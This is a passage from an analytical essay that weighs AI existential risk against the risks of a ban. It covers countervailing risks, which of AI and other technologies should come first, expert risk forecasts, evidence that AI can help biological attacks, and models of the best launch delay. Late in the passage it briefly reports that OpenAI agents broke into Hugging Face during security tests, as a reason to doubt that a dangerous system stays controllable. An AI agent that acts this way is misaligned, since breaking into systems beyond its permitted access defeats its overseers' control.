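The simple break-even rule depends only on the ratio of *g* to *f*. Someone who puts them at 2% and 3% needs the same 33% chance of success as someone who puts them at 40% and 60%. Yet many readers of Yudkowsky's article thought the decision depended on the size of the risk. A commenter on the EA Forum wrote that the plan made sense for someone who put the risk above 99%, but was "absolutely insane" for someone who put it below 20%, because it could start a nuclear war. A LessWrong commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought almost everyone would reject the plan at a risk of 1% and accept it at 50%.

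Enforcing a ban adds risk whether or not the ban holds. Suppose a ban has a 50% chance of holding, and enforcing it adds one percentage point of existential risk from war. Suppose also that a ban that holds removes the risk from an intelligence explosion, while a failed ban makes that risk 1.5 times what it would be if we went ahead. For someone who puts the risk of going ahead at 2%, the ban raises the total to 2.5%. For someone who puts it at 40%, the ban lowers the total to 31%. Only the second person should want the ban, even though both agree on how much riskier a failed ban is than going ahead.

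Harms from a ban count even if they do not threaten humanity's survival. The same reader feared that restrictions on AI would delay treatments for ageing by years or decades, and that hundreds of millions of people or more would die as a result. Another reader replied that a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent to 80 million deaths, which would justify several decades of safety research. Both figures are very uncertain, but comparing them shows why a ban is harder to justify when the risk is small.

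### Weighing one risk against another

Researchers studied this kind of choice long before Yudkowsky applied it to AI. In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener distinguish the *target risk*, which a policy aims to reduce, from *countervailing risks*, which it creates or increases. After the September 11 attacks, for example, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the next year, roughly six times the number of passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes.

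Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by whether they are the same kind of risk as the target risk and whether they fall on the same people. Their scheme applies to a ban on superintelligence as follows.

| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of danger** | *Offset*: a more careless developer builds the AI soon after the ban fails | *Transfer*: the ban fails a century later, and a later generation faces the AI |
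| **Different kind of danger** | *Substitution*: people die in a war over enforcement | *Transformation*: later generations live under a tyranny that began as enforcement |

Yudkowsky's 2001 argument was about an offset, which is the easiest case to calculate because both risks are of the same kind of disaster for the same people. The other cases require judging how bad tyranny is compared with extinction, or how much the present generation owes to later ones. Graham and Wiener also recommend looking for measures that reduce both the target risk and the countervailing risks. Better detection of secret laboratories would reduce both, because it would make the ban more likely to hold and a failure less dangerous.

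The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used similar reasoning in *Laws of Fear* (2005) to criticise the precautionary principle, under which governments should act against a possible harm without waiting for proof. He argued that the strong form of the principle forbids every option, because action and inaction both carry risks, and that people think it gives them guidance only because they overlook some of the dangers. For example, it could justify banning superintelligence, because superintelligence might kill everyone, but also rejecting the ban, because the ban might lead to tyranny.

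Sunstein accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. In such cases, governments may have reason to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, while still considering what they would give up by choosing it. The principle gives little guidance here because both going ahead and a failed ban could lead to extinction. To choose between them, governments need at least a rough idea of which is more likely to do so.

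### Objections to comparing risks

Nobody can measure *g*, *f* or *q*, so critics may say that the rule presents guesses as mathematics. A forum post, *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, advises people to give ranges instead of figures more precise than their beliefs. If *g* is between 10% and 40% and *f* between 30% and 90%, the required chance of success could be anything from zero to 89%, which is too wide a range to be useful. But the ratio of *f* to *g* may be easier to judge than either risk alone. If a failed ban would make catastrophe 1.2 to 1.5 times as likely as going ahead would, the required chance of success is between 17% and 33%, whatever the value of *g*. Someone who refuses to use numbers still has to guess, and other people will find that guess harder to criticise.

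People can also choose a baseline that suits their argument. Yudkowsky's example compares a failed ban with a careful project, but without a ban the careful project might not finish first. Suppose it had an even chance against a careless one with a 90% risk. The risk of going ahead would then be 55%, and to match that, a ban would need a 39% chance of holding, half the original figure. AI companies have an obvious interest in comparing themselves with a worse rival, while supporters of a ban may prefer to compare a ban with a developer who takes no precautions.

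The best protection against a misleading comparison is to include every serious proposal and let its opponents check the figures. Yudkowsky and Soares call the choice between developing AI at full speed and never developing it a false dichotomy, since a long halt is also possible. Their own proposal has alternatives too, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accepts in a note that governments might prefer smaller first steps that would not yet shut down AI research. If going ahead had a 20% risk, an immediate ban 30%, and smaller steps 12%, anyone who left out the smaller steps would wrongly conclude that going ahead was safest.

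One objection is that imposing a risk is morally different from failing to prevent one. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist called George, who is offered a job developing chemical weapons, which he hates. If he refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take the job. Williams thought that telling George to accept because the outcome would be better ignores his special responsibility for his own actions. Similarly, a developer who builds superintelligence exposes billions of people to a risk they never agreed to, while a government whose ban fails has at least tried to protect them.

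One can account for this distinction by giving more weight to risks that the decision-maker imposes. In the original example, going ahead would remain the better choice unless an imposed risk counted more than about 4.3 times as much as one that somebody else creates. The distinction also matters less to a government than to a developer, because a government's job includes protecting its citizens, so it is also responsible for a ban that foreseeably makes them less safe. The lack of consent is a harder objection to answer. Yudkowsky argues that a product that can kill people on the other side of the planet is a matter for international treaties, but his 2001 argument would have let one project take the risk for everybody.

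Finally, calling an option "less bad" can hide an unacceptable risk. A one-time 20% chance of extinction is better than 85.5%, but it is 2,000 times the 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death above which Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally regards a risk to members of the public as intolerable. Regulators would normally stop an activity that exceeded such a limit, but in Yudkowsky's example stopping it means attempting the ban, which has an even higher risk.

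The limit can still affect what people do after the comparison. If every known option exceeds it, the least dangerous is only a temporary choice, and governments have a strong reason to pay for safer ones. A developer who went ahead at a 20% risk would have to show that more time or money could not have reduced that risk. If a year of extra testing would have cut it to 15%, the developer could not justify skipping that testing on the grounds that a failed ban would have been worse.

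## Comparing AI with other dangerous technologies

Even a ban that held would leave people exposed to other technologies that could destroy civilisation. A safe superintelligence might protect them from those technologies. But people might build superintelligence more safely if the other technologies came first and they had more time to prepare. Which should come first depends more on how much each technology changes the danger of the others than on how dangerous each one is by itself.

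### AI and nanotechnology

In 2001 many people who worried about the far future feared molecular nanotechnology at least as much as AI. Its central machine would be an *assembler*, a device, not yet built, that could make a wide range of objects, atom by atom, from a detailed design. People feared that someone would use an assembler to make microscopic machines that copied themselves until they had destroyed the living world.

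Yudkowsky thought AI was intrinsically safer than nanotechnology, but called this "logically beside the point". He wanted AI to come first because he thought success with AI would reduce the risk from nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the risk from AI. He argued that AI is the only dangerous technology that people can give a conscience. A benevolent AI working on nanotechnology would develop defences against harmful replicators and refuse to design weapons, whereas an assembler would build whatever its owner asked for.

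Nanotechnology might make AI more dangerous by supplying the abundant computing power that Yudkowsky feared. He said that a roughly human-level AI running on a computer built with nanotechnology would amount to a superintelligence.

Bostrom reached the same conclusion in *Existential Risks* (2002), mainly because he expected a superintelligence to accelerate nanotechnology so much that the period between the first harmful replicators and adequate defences would be short. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), objects that this is far from obvious, since superintelligence would make the situation worse if it helped attackers more than defenders.

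### Working out the order

Suppose AI carries a 20% risk of existential catastrophe and another technology carries a 15% risk. If neither risk affects the other, the chance of surviving both is 0.80 × 0.85, or 68%, whichever comes first. The order matters only if surviving one technology changes the risk from the other.

Now assume that a safe AI would cut the other risk from 15% to 3%, while experience with the other technology would cut the AI risk only from 20% to 18%. The chance of surviving both is then 77.6% (0.80 × 0.97) if AI comes first and 69.7% (0.85 × 0.82) if it comes second. AI should come first in this case even though it is the more dangerous technology. The table compares this result with those under some other assumptions.

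| Assumption | AI risk if first / second | Other risk if first / second | Total risk, AI first | Total risk, AI second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither affects the other | 20% / 20% | 15% / 15% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
| Safe AI greatly reduces the other risk | 20% / 18% | 15% / 3% | 22.4% | 30.3% |
| The wait also makes AI much safer | 20% / 8% | 15% / 3% | 22.4% | 21.8% |
| The other technology makes AI more dangerous | 20% / 30% | 15% / 3% | 22.4% | 40.5% |
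| AI helps attackers more than defenders | 20% / 18% | 15% / 25% | 40.0% | 30.3% |

Let *a* be the AI risk if AI comes first and *a*′ if it comes second, and let *n* and *n*′ be the same for the other technology. AI should come first when

(1 − *n*′)/(1 − *n*) > (1 − *a*′)/(1 − *a*)

The left side is the factor by which already having AI improves the chance of surviving the other technology, and the right side is the factor by which waiting improves the chance of surviving AI. In the second row of the table, these are 1.14 and 1.025. They would be equal if *a*′ were about 8.7%, so waiting is better only if it cuts the AI risk by more than half.

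People who think AI is very dangerous need a much smaller reduction in AI risk to prefer waiting. If a delay cuts the AI risk from 20% to 10%, developing AI second has a total risk of 23.5%, slightly worse than the 22.4% for developing it first. If a delay cuts the AI risk from 90% to 80%, developing AI second has a total risk of 83%, much better than the 90.3% for developing it first. The ten-point cut doubles the chance of surviving AI when the risk starts at 90%, but raises it by only an eighth when the risk starts at 20%. Yudkowsky's later pessimism about AI would therefore undermine his 2001 ranking even if he still believed everything he wrote about nanotechnology.

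For the same reason, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total risk when AI risk is high compared with all other risks, and to raise it when AI risk is comparatively low. The rule works only if delay makes AI safer. If AI risk would stay at 90% however long people waited, that would be a reason to avoid AI altogether, but not a reason to develop it after other dangerous technologies.

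### Speeding up protection

Bostrom calls the general strategy *differential technological development*. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He proposed it because he thought no ban on a commercially valuable technology was likely to be completely effective. In biotechnology, he recommended promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

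The strategy still needs temporary bans. Bostrom imagined that a laboratory had just built an assembler, that designs for dangerous replicators were already on the internet, and that defences would take much longer to develop. He thought countries would then have to restrict assemblers until the defences were ready, and use force against any country that refused. Changing the order in which two technologies arrive often means delaying one of them, and the attempt can fail in the same ways as a ban on AI. Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, since a front-door lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar.

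Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea in 2022 by distinguishing three ways one technology can lower the risk of another. A *safety technology* makes the dangerous technology itself less harmful, a *defensive technology* limits the damage it does, and a *substitute* provides similar benefits with less risk. For superintelligence, these might be, respectively, better methods of controlling AI, more secure computer networks, and the specialised Tool AI that Aguirre favours.

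Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related programme in his essay *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He calls it *d/acc*, where *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and *acc* stands for acceleration. Buterin wants inventors to concentrate on technologies that make attacks harder without giving a central authority more power, such as cleaner indoor air, early detection of epidemics and software proven to be free of certain faults. This would carry less risk of tyranny than Bostrom's surveillance proposals, but it would not stop a superintelligence that could get round every human defence. In a 2025 sequel, Buterin suggested preparing to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency.

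#### Deciding what counts as protection

Nielsen's main criticism of differential development is that people disagree about which technologies are protective. A missile shield protects a country but might tempt it to strike first, because it would have less reason to fear retaliation. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack helps deter such attacks, but it is also a means of mass killing. Brain–computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or help companies and governments influence what people think. Even vaccines could help an attacker who had immunised his own side. Geoengineering might limit climate change or disrupt the Indian monsoon.

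Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default, whereas Bostrom listed it as a technology that reduces risk. Bostrom's list also included superintelligence. Nielsen suspects that few people would now put it there, and wonders how much such judgements depend on what people are worried about at the time. He also thinks it at least plausible that people will need superintelligence for defensive work.

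These examples show that a technology's name is a poor guide to its effect, but not that every classification is arbitrary. Nielsen, for example, thinks vaccines are protective overall. In practice, the effect usually depends on who would get the technology and what others would already have by then. Nielsen recommends that independent evaluators regularly reassess each line of work. Without such checks, a funder may be supporting offensive work that was classified as defensive ten years ago.

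Markets already encourage protection when customers bear the danger themselves. After several crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Nielsen argues that this feedback works badly for risks that are slow, hard to measure or spread across everyone. A laboratory that makes a pandemic slightly more likely doesn't lose customers as a result, so governments or charities usually have to pay for protection.

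### State risks, step risks and brain emulation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. A *state risk* comes from being in a certain situation and grows the longer people stay in it. For example, the longer people go without a way to deflect asteroids, the more likely it is that one will strike. A *step risk* comes from a transition, such as the creation of superintelligence, and people face it once.

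A state risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 10% over a century, so a long wait for AI can be dangerous even if each year is fairly safe. A step risk depends on how well people have prepared. The 15% in the table is a step risk, which people face once, when the other technology arrives. If it were a state risk that a safe superintelligence would end, its size would depend on how long people had to wait.

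According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book, he judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI. This made him less eager for superintelligence to arrive early than he had been in 2002. He also concluded that faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad, for reasons much like Yudkowsky's, although Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 against slowing computing relative to other technologies.

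The reading group's summary also includes an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect roughly 10²² stars but no sign of a civilisation that has spread among them, so some step between a lifeless star and such a civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of humanity, something usually destroys civilisations at about our stage. The cause is probably not runaway AI, because an AI that spread through space would be as visible as a civilisation that did. Amodei inferred that the risks people face before AI might be worse than Bostrom thought. However, the hard step may be in the past, for example at the origin of life, and an AI could destroy its makers without ever leaving their planet. The argument is a reason for modesty about unknown dangers, but it is too uncertain to quantify them.

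*Whole brain emulation* might seem a safer technology to develop before AI. Engineers would scan a human brain in great detail and run a working copy on a computer. Such a copy might share human values, and psychologists already know something about how human minds behave. Bostrom gave three reasons for doubting that this would help:

- Research on emulation might first produce *neuromorphic AI*, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a whole person. It could be powerful and hard to understand, and might lack human values. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom wrote that this spillover would probably happen before emulation succeeded.
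- A copy good enough to do useful work might still be a distorted version of a person, and many undistorted people are not especially kind.
- Other forms of AI would probably follow, so people would have to survive two transitions.

If building AI directly carried a 20% risk and emulation carried a 10% risk of its own, emulation would have to cut the later AI risk to below about 11% to reduce the total. If the research also had an even chance of producing neuromorphic AI instead, with a 30% risk, and emulation otherwise cut the later AI risk to 12%, the total would be about 25%, higher than the risk of building AI directly. The second transition, from emulation to AI, might be gentler, since emulated researchers could think as fast as the new AI and would be closer to it in ability. Bostrom thought emulation first would be more attractive to someone who doubted that ordinary people could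 ever solve the control problem.

In the same article, Bostrom suggested that the most attractive path might be to improve human intelligence first, perhaps by genetic engineering. Yudkowsky and Soares now want AI development halted to allow time for this. Cleverer people would probably advance AI faster as well as make it safer, but if most of the danger is a step risk, the earlier arrival would do little harm as long as preparation gained more than AI development did. However, children born with greater abilities would need at least twenty years to become researchers, and nobody has shown that genetic changes could raise intelligence enough to matter.

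### How large the risks are

Experts have estimated the risks from different technologies several times. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom polled participants, mostly academics, at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, published his own estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on short-term questions. Participants first forecast alone, then exchanged arguments in teams. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and persuasive reasoning.

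| | Conference poll, 2008 | Ord, 2020 | Experts, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 2% | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 5% | No separate figure | Not asked | Not asked |
| All causes | 19% | 17% | 6% | 1% |

The columns measure slightly different things. Ord's figures are for existential catastrophe, including permanent collapse, over a hundred years, while the others are medians for human extinction by 2100. Ord warned that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. The list of technologies compared with AI also changed over time, since nanotechnology tied with AI in 2008 but had no separate line in the later estimates.

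AI ranks above engineered pandemics in all four columns. Ord and the tournament experts rated AI about three times as dangerous, and the superforecasters rated it about forty times as dangerous. They disagreed far more about the absolute levels of risk. The experts' estimate for engineered pandemics was a hundred times the superforecasters', and months of argument did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

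In a later project, the same institute had 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, study each other's reasons for several weeks. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. When the institute checked the tournament's short-term predictions in 2025, it found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. For example, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. But people whose short-term predictions were more accurate did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, so the results are no reason to prefer either group's estimates of extinction risk.

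These figures also cannot be used to decide which technology should come first, because forecasters estimated the risk from each source under whatever order of arrival they expected. Someone who gave engineered pandemics a 1% risk may already have assumed that AI would help attackers, or that it would prevent most attacks. For the ordering calculation, a panel would have to estimate the risk from engineered pandemics twice, once assuming that superintelligence arrives early and once assuming that it arrives late.

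### Whether AI makes biological attacks more likely

In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 biosecurity and biology experts estimated the yearly chance that a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, would kill more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if an AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. It fell to 0.4% if governments also required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and AI developers put strong safeguards on their models. Over ten years, these rates correspond to chances of about 3%, 14% and 4%.

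Most of the experts thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model reached it in April 2025. o3 scored 44% on the full Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio helped to create, while virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to suit their own expertise. The forecasts are still opinions about rare events, and an epidemic with 100,000 deaths is far from an existential catastrophe. But the experts expected AI to affect biological risk, and most of them misjudged how soon it would reach that level.

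Test scores are weak evidence of what a beginner could do in a laboratory. The research group Active Site studied this in a randomised trial between June and August 2025, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they attempted tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use AI models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

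The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For instance, 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists. But it could not rule out a substantial benefit, and it did not test trained biologists, who might need help with only one or two steps. AI models have improved considerably since then.

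Trials without laboratory work have found larger effects. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked small groups to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored 63%, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stricter protection, so it applied that protection as a precaution. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and other organisations, found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it on biological questions they could answer at a computer. AI can explain a procedure better than it can teach someone to notice that a cell culture looks wrong, so one would expect a smaller effect in the laboratory trial if much of the skill is tacit, like that of the nuclear weapons designers described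 earlier.

Specialised models may matter more for experts. In September 2025, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that an AI model had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made about 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. Such viruses might treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The model's developers reduced the danger by excluding viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data, but this safeguard works only if nobody else adds them back.

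AI also helps defenders. Microsoft researchers reported in October 2025 that AI could redesign the genetic sequences of known toxins so that DNA companies' screening software often missed them. They then worked with the software's suppliers to improve it, and the new version caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. AI can also speed up the design of vaccines and drugs, but these have to be tested in clinical trials and manufactured before they protect anyone, whereas an attacker doesn't need regulatory approval.

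On balance, the models of 2025 and 2026 probably raise biological risk somewhat, though nobody has measured the increase well. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim, because he was writing about an AI that is both benevolent and very capable, and no existing model is reliably either. But the evidence shows that people must go through a period when AI can help an attacker but cannot yet protect everyone.

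The calculation should include the risk during that period. In the main example, developing AI first carried a total risk of 22.4%. Adding a 4% chance of a biological catastrophe on the way to superintelligence raises the total to about 25.5%, still below the 30.3% for developing AI second. Developing AI first is safer unless the risk along the way exceeds about 10%. That threshold is higher if today's models would remain in use under a ban, because developing AI second would then carry some of the same risk.

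### When AI speeds up everything else

AI may be more like a faster way of producing all the other technologies than like one technology among several, which is how this comparison treats it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a century of discoveries compressed into a decade. The century from 1925 to 2025 brought penicillin and the structure of DNA, but also the atomic bomb and biological weapons. If a superintelligence makes nanotechnology possible within a few years, developing AI first would mean getting nanotechnology and much else almost immediately afterward.

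Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, makes a similar point about "recipes for ruin", simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage cheaply, like Bostrom's bomb made of glass and metal. He thinks people will probably discover some eventually, and that superintelligence would speed this up. Perfect control of AI would not remove this danger, because a superintelligence that obeyed every order would be disastrous in the hands of a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to obtain weapons of mass destruction.

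If AI makes other dangerous technologies arrive sooner, the total risk depends on how well people prepare as well as on the speed. For example, ten technologies that each carried a 2% risk if they arrived over a century would carry a total risk of about 18%. If they arrived within a decade and the haste doubled each risk, the total would be about 34%. If AI also helped people prepare so well that each risk fell to 1%, the total would be under 10%. AI would need to improve institutions and defences as quickly as it improves weapons, but people can adopt a new weapon design much faster than they can reform a government.

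The order in which technologies arrive still matters within the faster decade. Nielsen notes that the danger of a technology depends partly on what people have already built, such as whether a missile shield comes before or after long-range missiles. Developers could use AI for vaccines, detection and computer security before offering it for open-ended biological design. But there may be no defence against some recipes. AI would reduce the risk from those only by helping people avoid or suppress their discovery, which brings back the problems of surveillance and central power.

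Some of AI's protective benefits may not require superintelligence. The legal scholar John McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, argued that AI could act as "a fire alarm" for dangers from nanotechnology and biotechnology by finding connections between policies and consequences that people would miss. He thought AI could help in this way even if it never surpassed people. Partly for this reason, and partly because he thought fear of AI rested on the mistaken belief that machines would share human malevolence, he favored government support for friendly AI and opposed heavy regulation. But an AI might still do harm while pursuing goals that involve no malice.

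His argument about weaker AI also suggests a third option, which is to use limited, specialised systems to reduce the other technology's risk before building superintelligence. If they cut that risk from 15% to 5%, and superintelligence then carried an 18% risk, the total would be about 22.1%, slightly below the 22.4% for superintelligence first. The 5% is an assumption, and the existing trials do not show whether specialised AI could achieve it. Anyone who argues that people need superintelligence soon to protect them from other technologies should therefore explain why less powerful AI could not provide most of that protection.

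## Comparing dates: how long a delay is worth

An AI project that is too dangerous today might be worth attempting in twenty years. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but in the meantime people remain exposed to pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that a safe superintelligence might have removed. A permanent ban is an endless delay, so the same calculation applies whether AI is built now, later or never.

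### The delay rule

The background risk, *b*, is the yearly existential risk from everything except advanced AI. We assume for now that a successful launch of superintelligence would end this risk. Waiting another year then lowers the total risk if AI risk falls by more than *b* during that year.

Suppose AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, and the background risk *b* is 0.3% a year. The first year of waiting cuts AI risk by two percentage points and adds 0.3 points of background risk, so it is clearly worthwhile. Each later year cuts AI risk by less. After about 18 years AI risk is down to 3%, and another year of waiting would cut it by only 0.3 points, which the added background risk would offset.

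| Years of waiting | AI risk at launch | Background risk during the wait | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 5 | 11.8% | 1.5% | 13.1% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 18 | 3.0% | 5.3% | 8.1% |
| 30 | 0.8% | 8.6% | 9.4% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 13.9% | 14.0% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 26.0% | 26.0% |

Waiting ten years brings most of the benefit, and the total changes little between ten and thirty years, so nobody needs to find the exact date.

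The rule is slightly approximate, because a background catastrophe makes no difference if the launch would have failed anyway. If *p* is the current AI risk, the exact condition is that AI risk falls by more than *b* × (1 − *p*) in the year. Using the exact condition lengthens the best wait in the example by less than a year.

Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, studied the same trade-off and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The 3% risk in the example is such a gamble. Binder also warned that it is rational for selfish developers who value their own survival to accept higher risks than humanity should. With better safety methods, a selfish developer might then launch sooner, so total risk would not always fall.

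The wait is longest, at about 24 years, when safety progress is slow but useful, reducing AI risk by around 4% a year. If the risk fell by only 1% of itself each year, the first year would remove 0.2 percentage points, which is less than *b*, so there would be no reason to wait. If the risk halved every year, most of it would be gone after about five years.

### When never is better than later

How bad it is to wait forever depends mainly on *b*. If *b* is 0.3% a year, the cumulative background risk would reach 20% in about 74 years, and a permanent ban would have exposed people to as much danger as an immediate launch. At 0.01% a year, this would take about 2,200 years.

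| Yearly background risk | Best wait in the example | Years until background risk reaches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 22 |
| 0.3% | 18 | 74 |
| 0.1% | 28 | 223 |
| 0.01% | 50 | 2,231 |

The 0.3% used here is higher than most forecasters would accept. Subtracting AI's share from the previous section's totals for all causes leaves roughly 0.01% a year for the superforecasters and 0.15% for the 2008 conference. With those values, the best wait would be about 25 to 50 years.

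If background risk stays constant, a permanent ban always ends up riskier than launching, because even a tiny yearly risk adds up to near certainty over enough time. The ban can be safer only if people reduce background risk without AI. Suppose better vaccines, arms control and other measures halve *b* every twenty years, starting from 0.3%. The total background risk from now on is then about 8%. If AI risk stays at 20% however long people wait, never launching is much safer.

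But if AI risk in that world also falls by a tenth each year, it eventually drops below the background risk still to come, and launching late is then safer than never launching. Permanent prevention is therefore the safest choice only if AI risk at every future date would exceed all the background risk remaining after that date. That could happen if background risk is very low, people can reduce it by other means, or AI never becomes much safer. The ban's own risks, such as permanent tyranny, would make this condition harder to meet.

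### If AI does not end background risk

All these figures depend on the assumption that a successful launch ends background risk, but it might not. Countries with obedient superintelligences could still fight each other, and AI might help people invent new weapons faster than defences against them.

If a launch would reduce background risk but not eliminate it, each year of waiting adds only the difference between the risk without AI and the risk with it. If AI would halve *b* from 0.3% to 0.15%, for example, the best wait in the main example rises from 18 to about 25 years, and a 20% launch risk is equivalent to about 150 years of waiting instead of 74.

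If AI would leave background risk unchanged, launching it would only add danger. Waiting would be right as long as AI was getting any safer, and never launching would be safest, although people would lose AI's benefits. Anyone who argues for an early launch on grounds of safety therefore has to show that AI would greatly reduce background risk, which nobody has yet shown.

### Counting the people alive today

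The delay rule counts only whether humanity survives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead counts the expected remaining years of life of people now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that acted for people's benefit could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

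In his simplest model, people live 40 more years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 more after a successful launch. The second figure is based on everyone keeping the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever. If a failed launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance of failure. This is true when *x* is below about 97%. If people would live only 60 more years after a successful launch, the limit would be 33%.

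The result depends heavily on how people value distant years. If each year of life counts 3% less than the one before, the same calculation gives a limit of about 44%. Life would also improve in many ways after a successful launch. If each year were then twice as good as a year now, the limit would rise to about 72%.

Bostrom then let the launch date vary. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ the rate after it, *p*₀ the initial AI risk and *r* the continuous rate at which that risk falls, the best wait is

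*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

A negative result means launching at once. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a delay of eight months. The formula is the exact delay rule with the death rate of individuals in place of *b*. Bostrom's death rate is 1/40, or 2.5% a year, more than eight times the 0.3% used earlier, so waiting looks much worse.

But 2.5% a year is too high for the near future. With more than eight billion people alive, 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.76% a year. The average person can still have 40 years left because most people alive are young and will die decades from now. With 0.76% in the formula, the best wait is about eleven years, or perhaps ten if we allow for the death rate rising as today's population ages.

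| What the comparison counts | Best wait | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's survival, with *b* at 0.3% | 18 years | 3% |
| Years of life of people now alive, with a 2.5% death rate | 8 months | 19% |
| The same, with each later year counting 3% less | 2.6 years | 15% |
| Years of life of people now alive, with today's 0.76% death rate | 11 years | 6% |

Long delays can also be best in Bostrom's model. The main table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives an optimal wait of nearly fourteen years if the initial risk is 80% and falls by a tenth each year. The best option in the table is never to launch if the risk is 99% and there is no safety progress.

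#### A short pause at the end

In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the time needed to develop a system from a pause before fully deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them. In his scenarios, AI risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about the first four months, 25% for the next year, and between 2% and 10% a year after that.

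As a result, the best pause is usually short. If the system is five years away and safety research removes 5% of the risk each year until then, an initial risk of 20% justifies a pause of about nine months, and an initial risk of 50% justifies one of sixteen months. If developers could also speed up the earlier work, doing so would often be best under the model. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

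The advice to hurry depends on these rates, which he chose himself. It also depends on researchers being able to study a dangerous system without losing control of it, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during security tests are a reason to doubt that they can. Finally, it depends on the developer being able to stop at the right moment, which is harder in an intelligence explosion, when a few months might bring several years of progress.

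Fixing a date in advance is also worse than deciding as evidence comes in. Bostrom models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a 5% or an 80% risk. The safer kind would pass a test 95% of the time and the more dangerous kind 20% of the time, so one pass raises the odds that the system is the safer kind to almost five to one. One test would do little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing increases the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%.

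#### Who gains from an early launch

How long it is worth waiting varies widely between people. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with ten years left to live should accept a 50% risk after about four months of waiting, while someone with sixty years left should wait nearly thirteen years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of social policy do, generally favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose.

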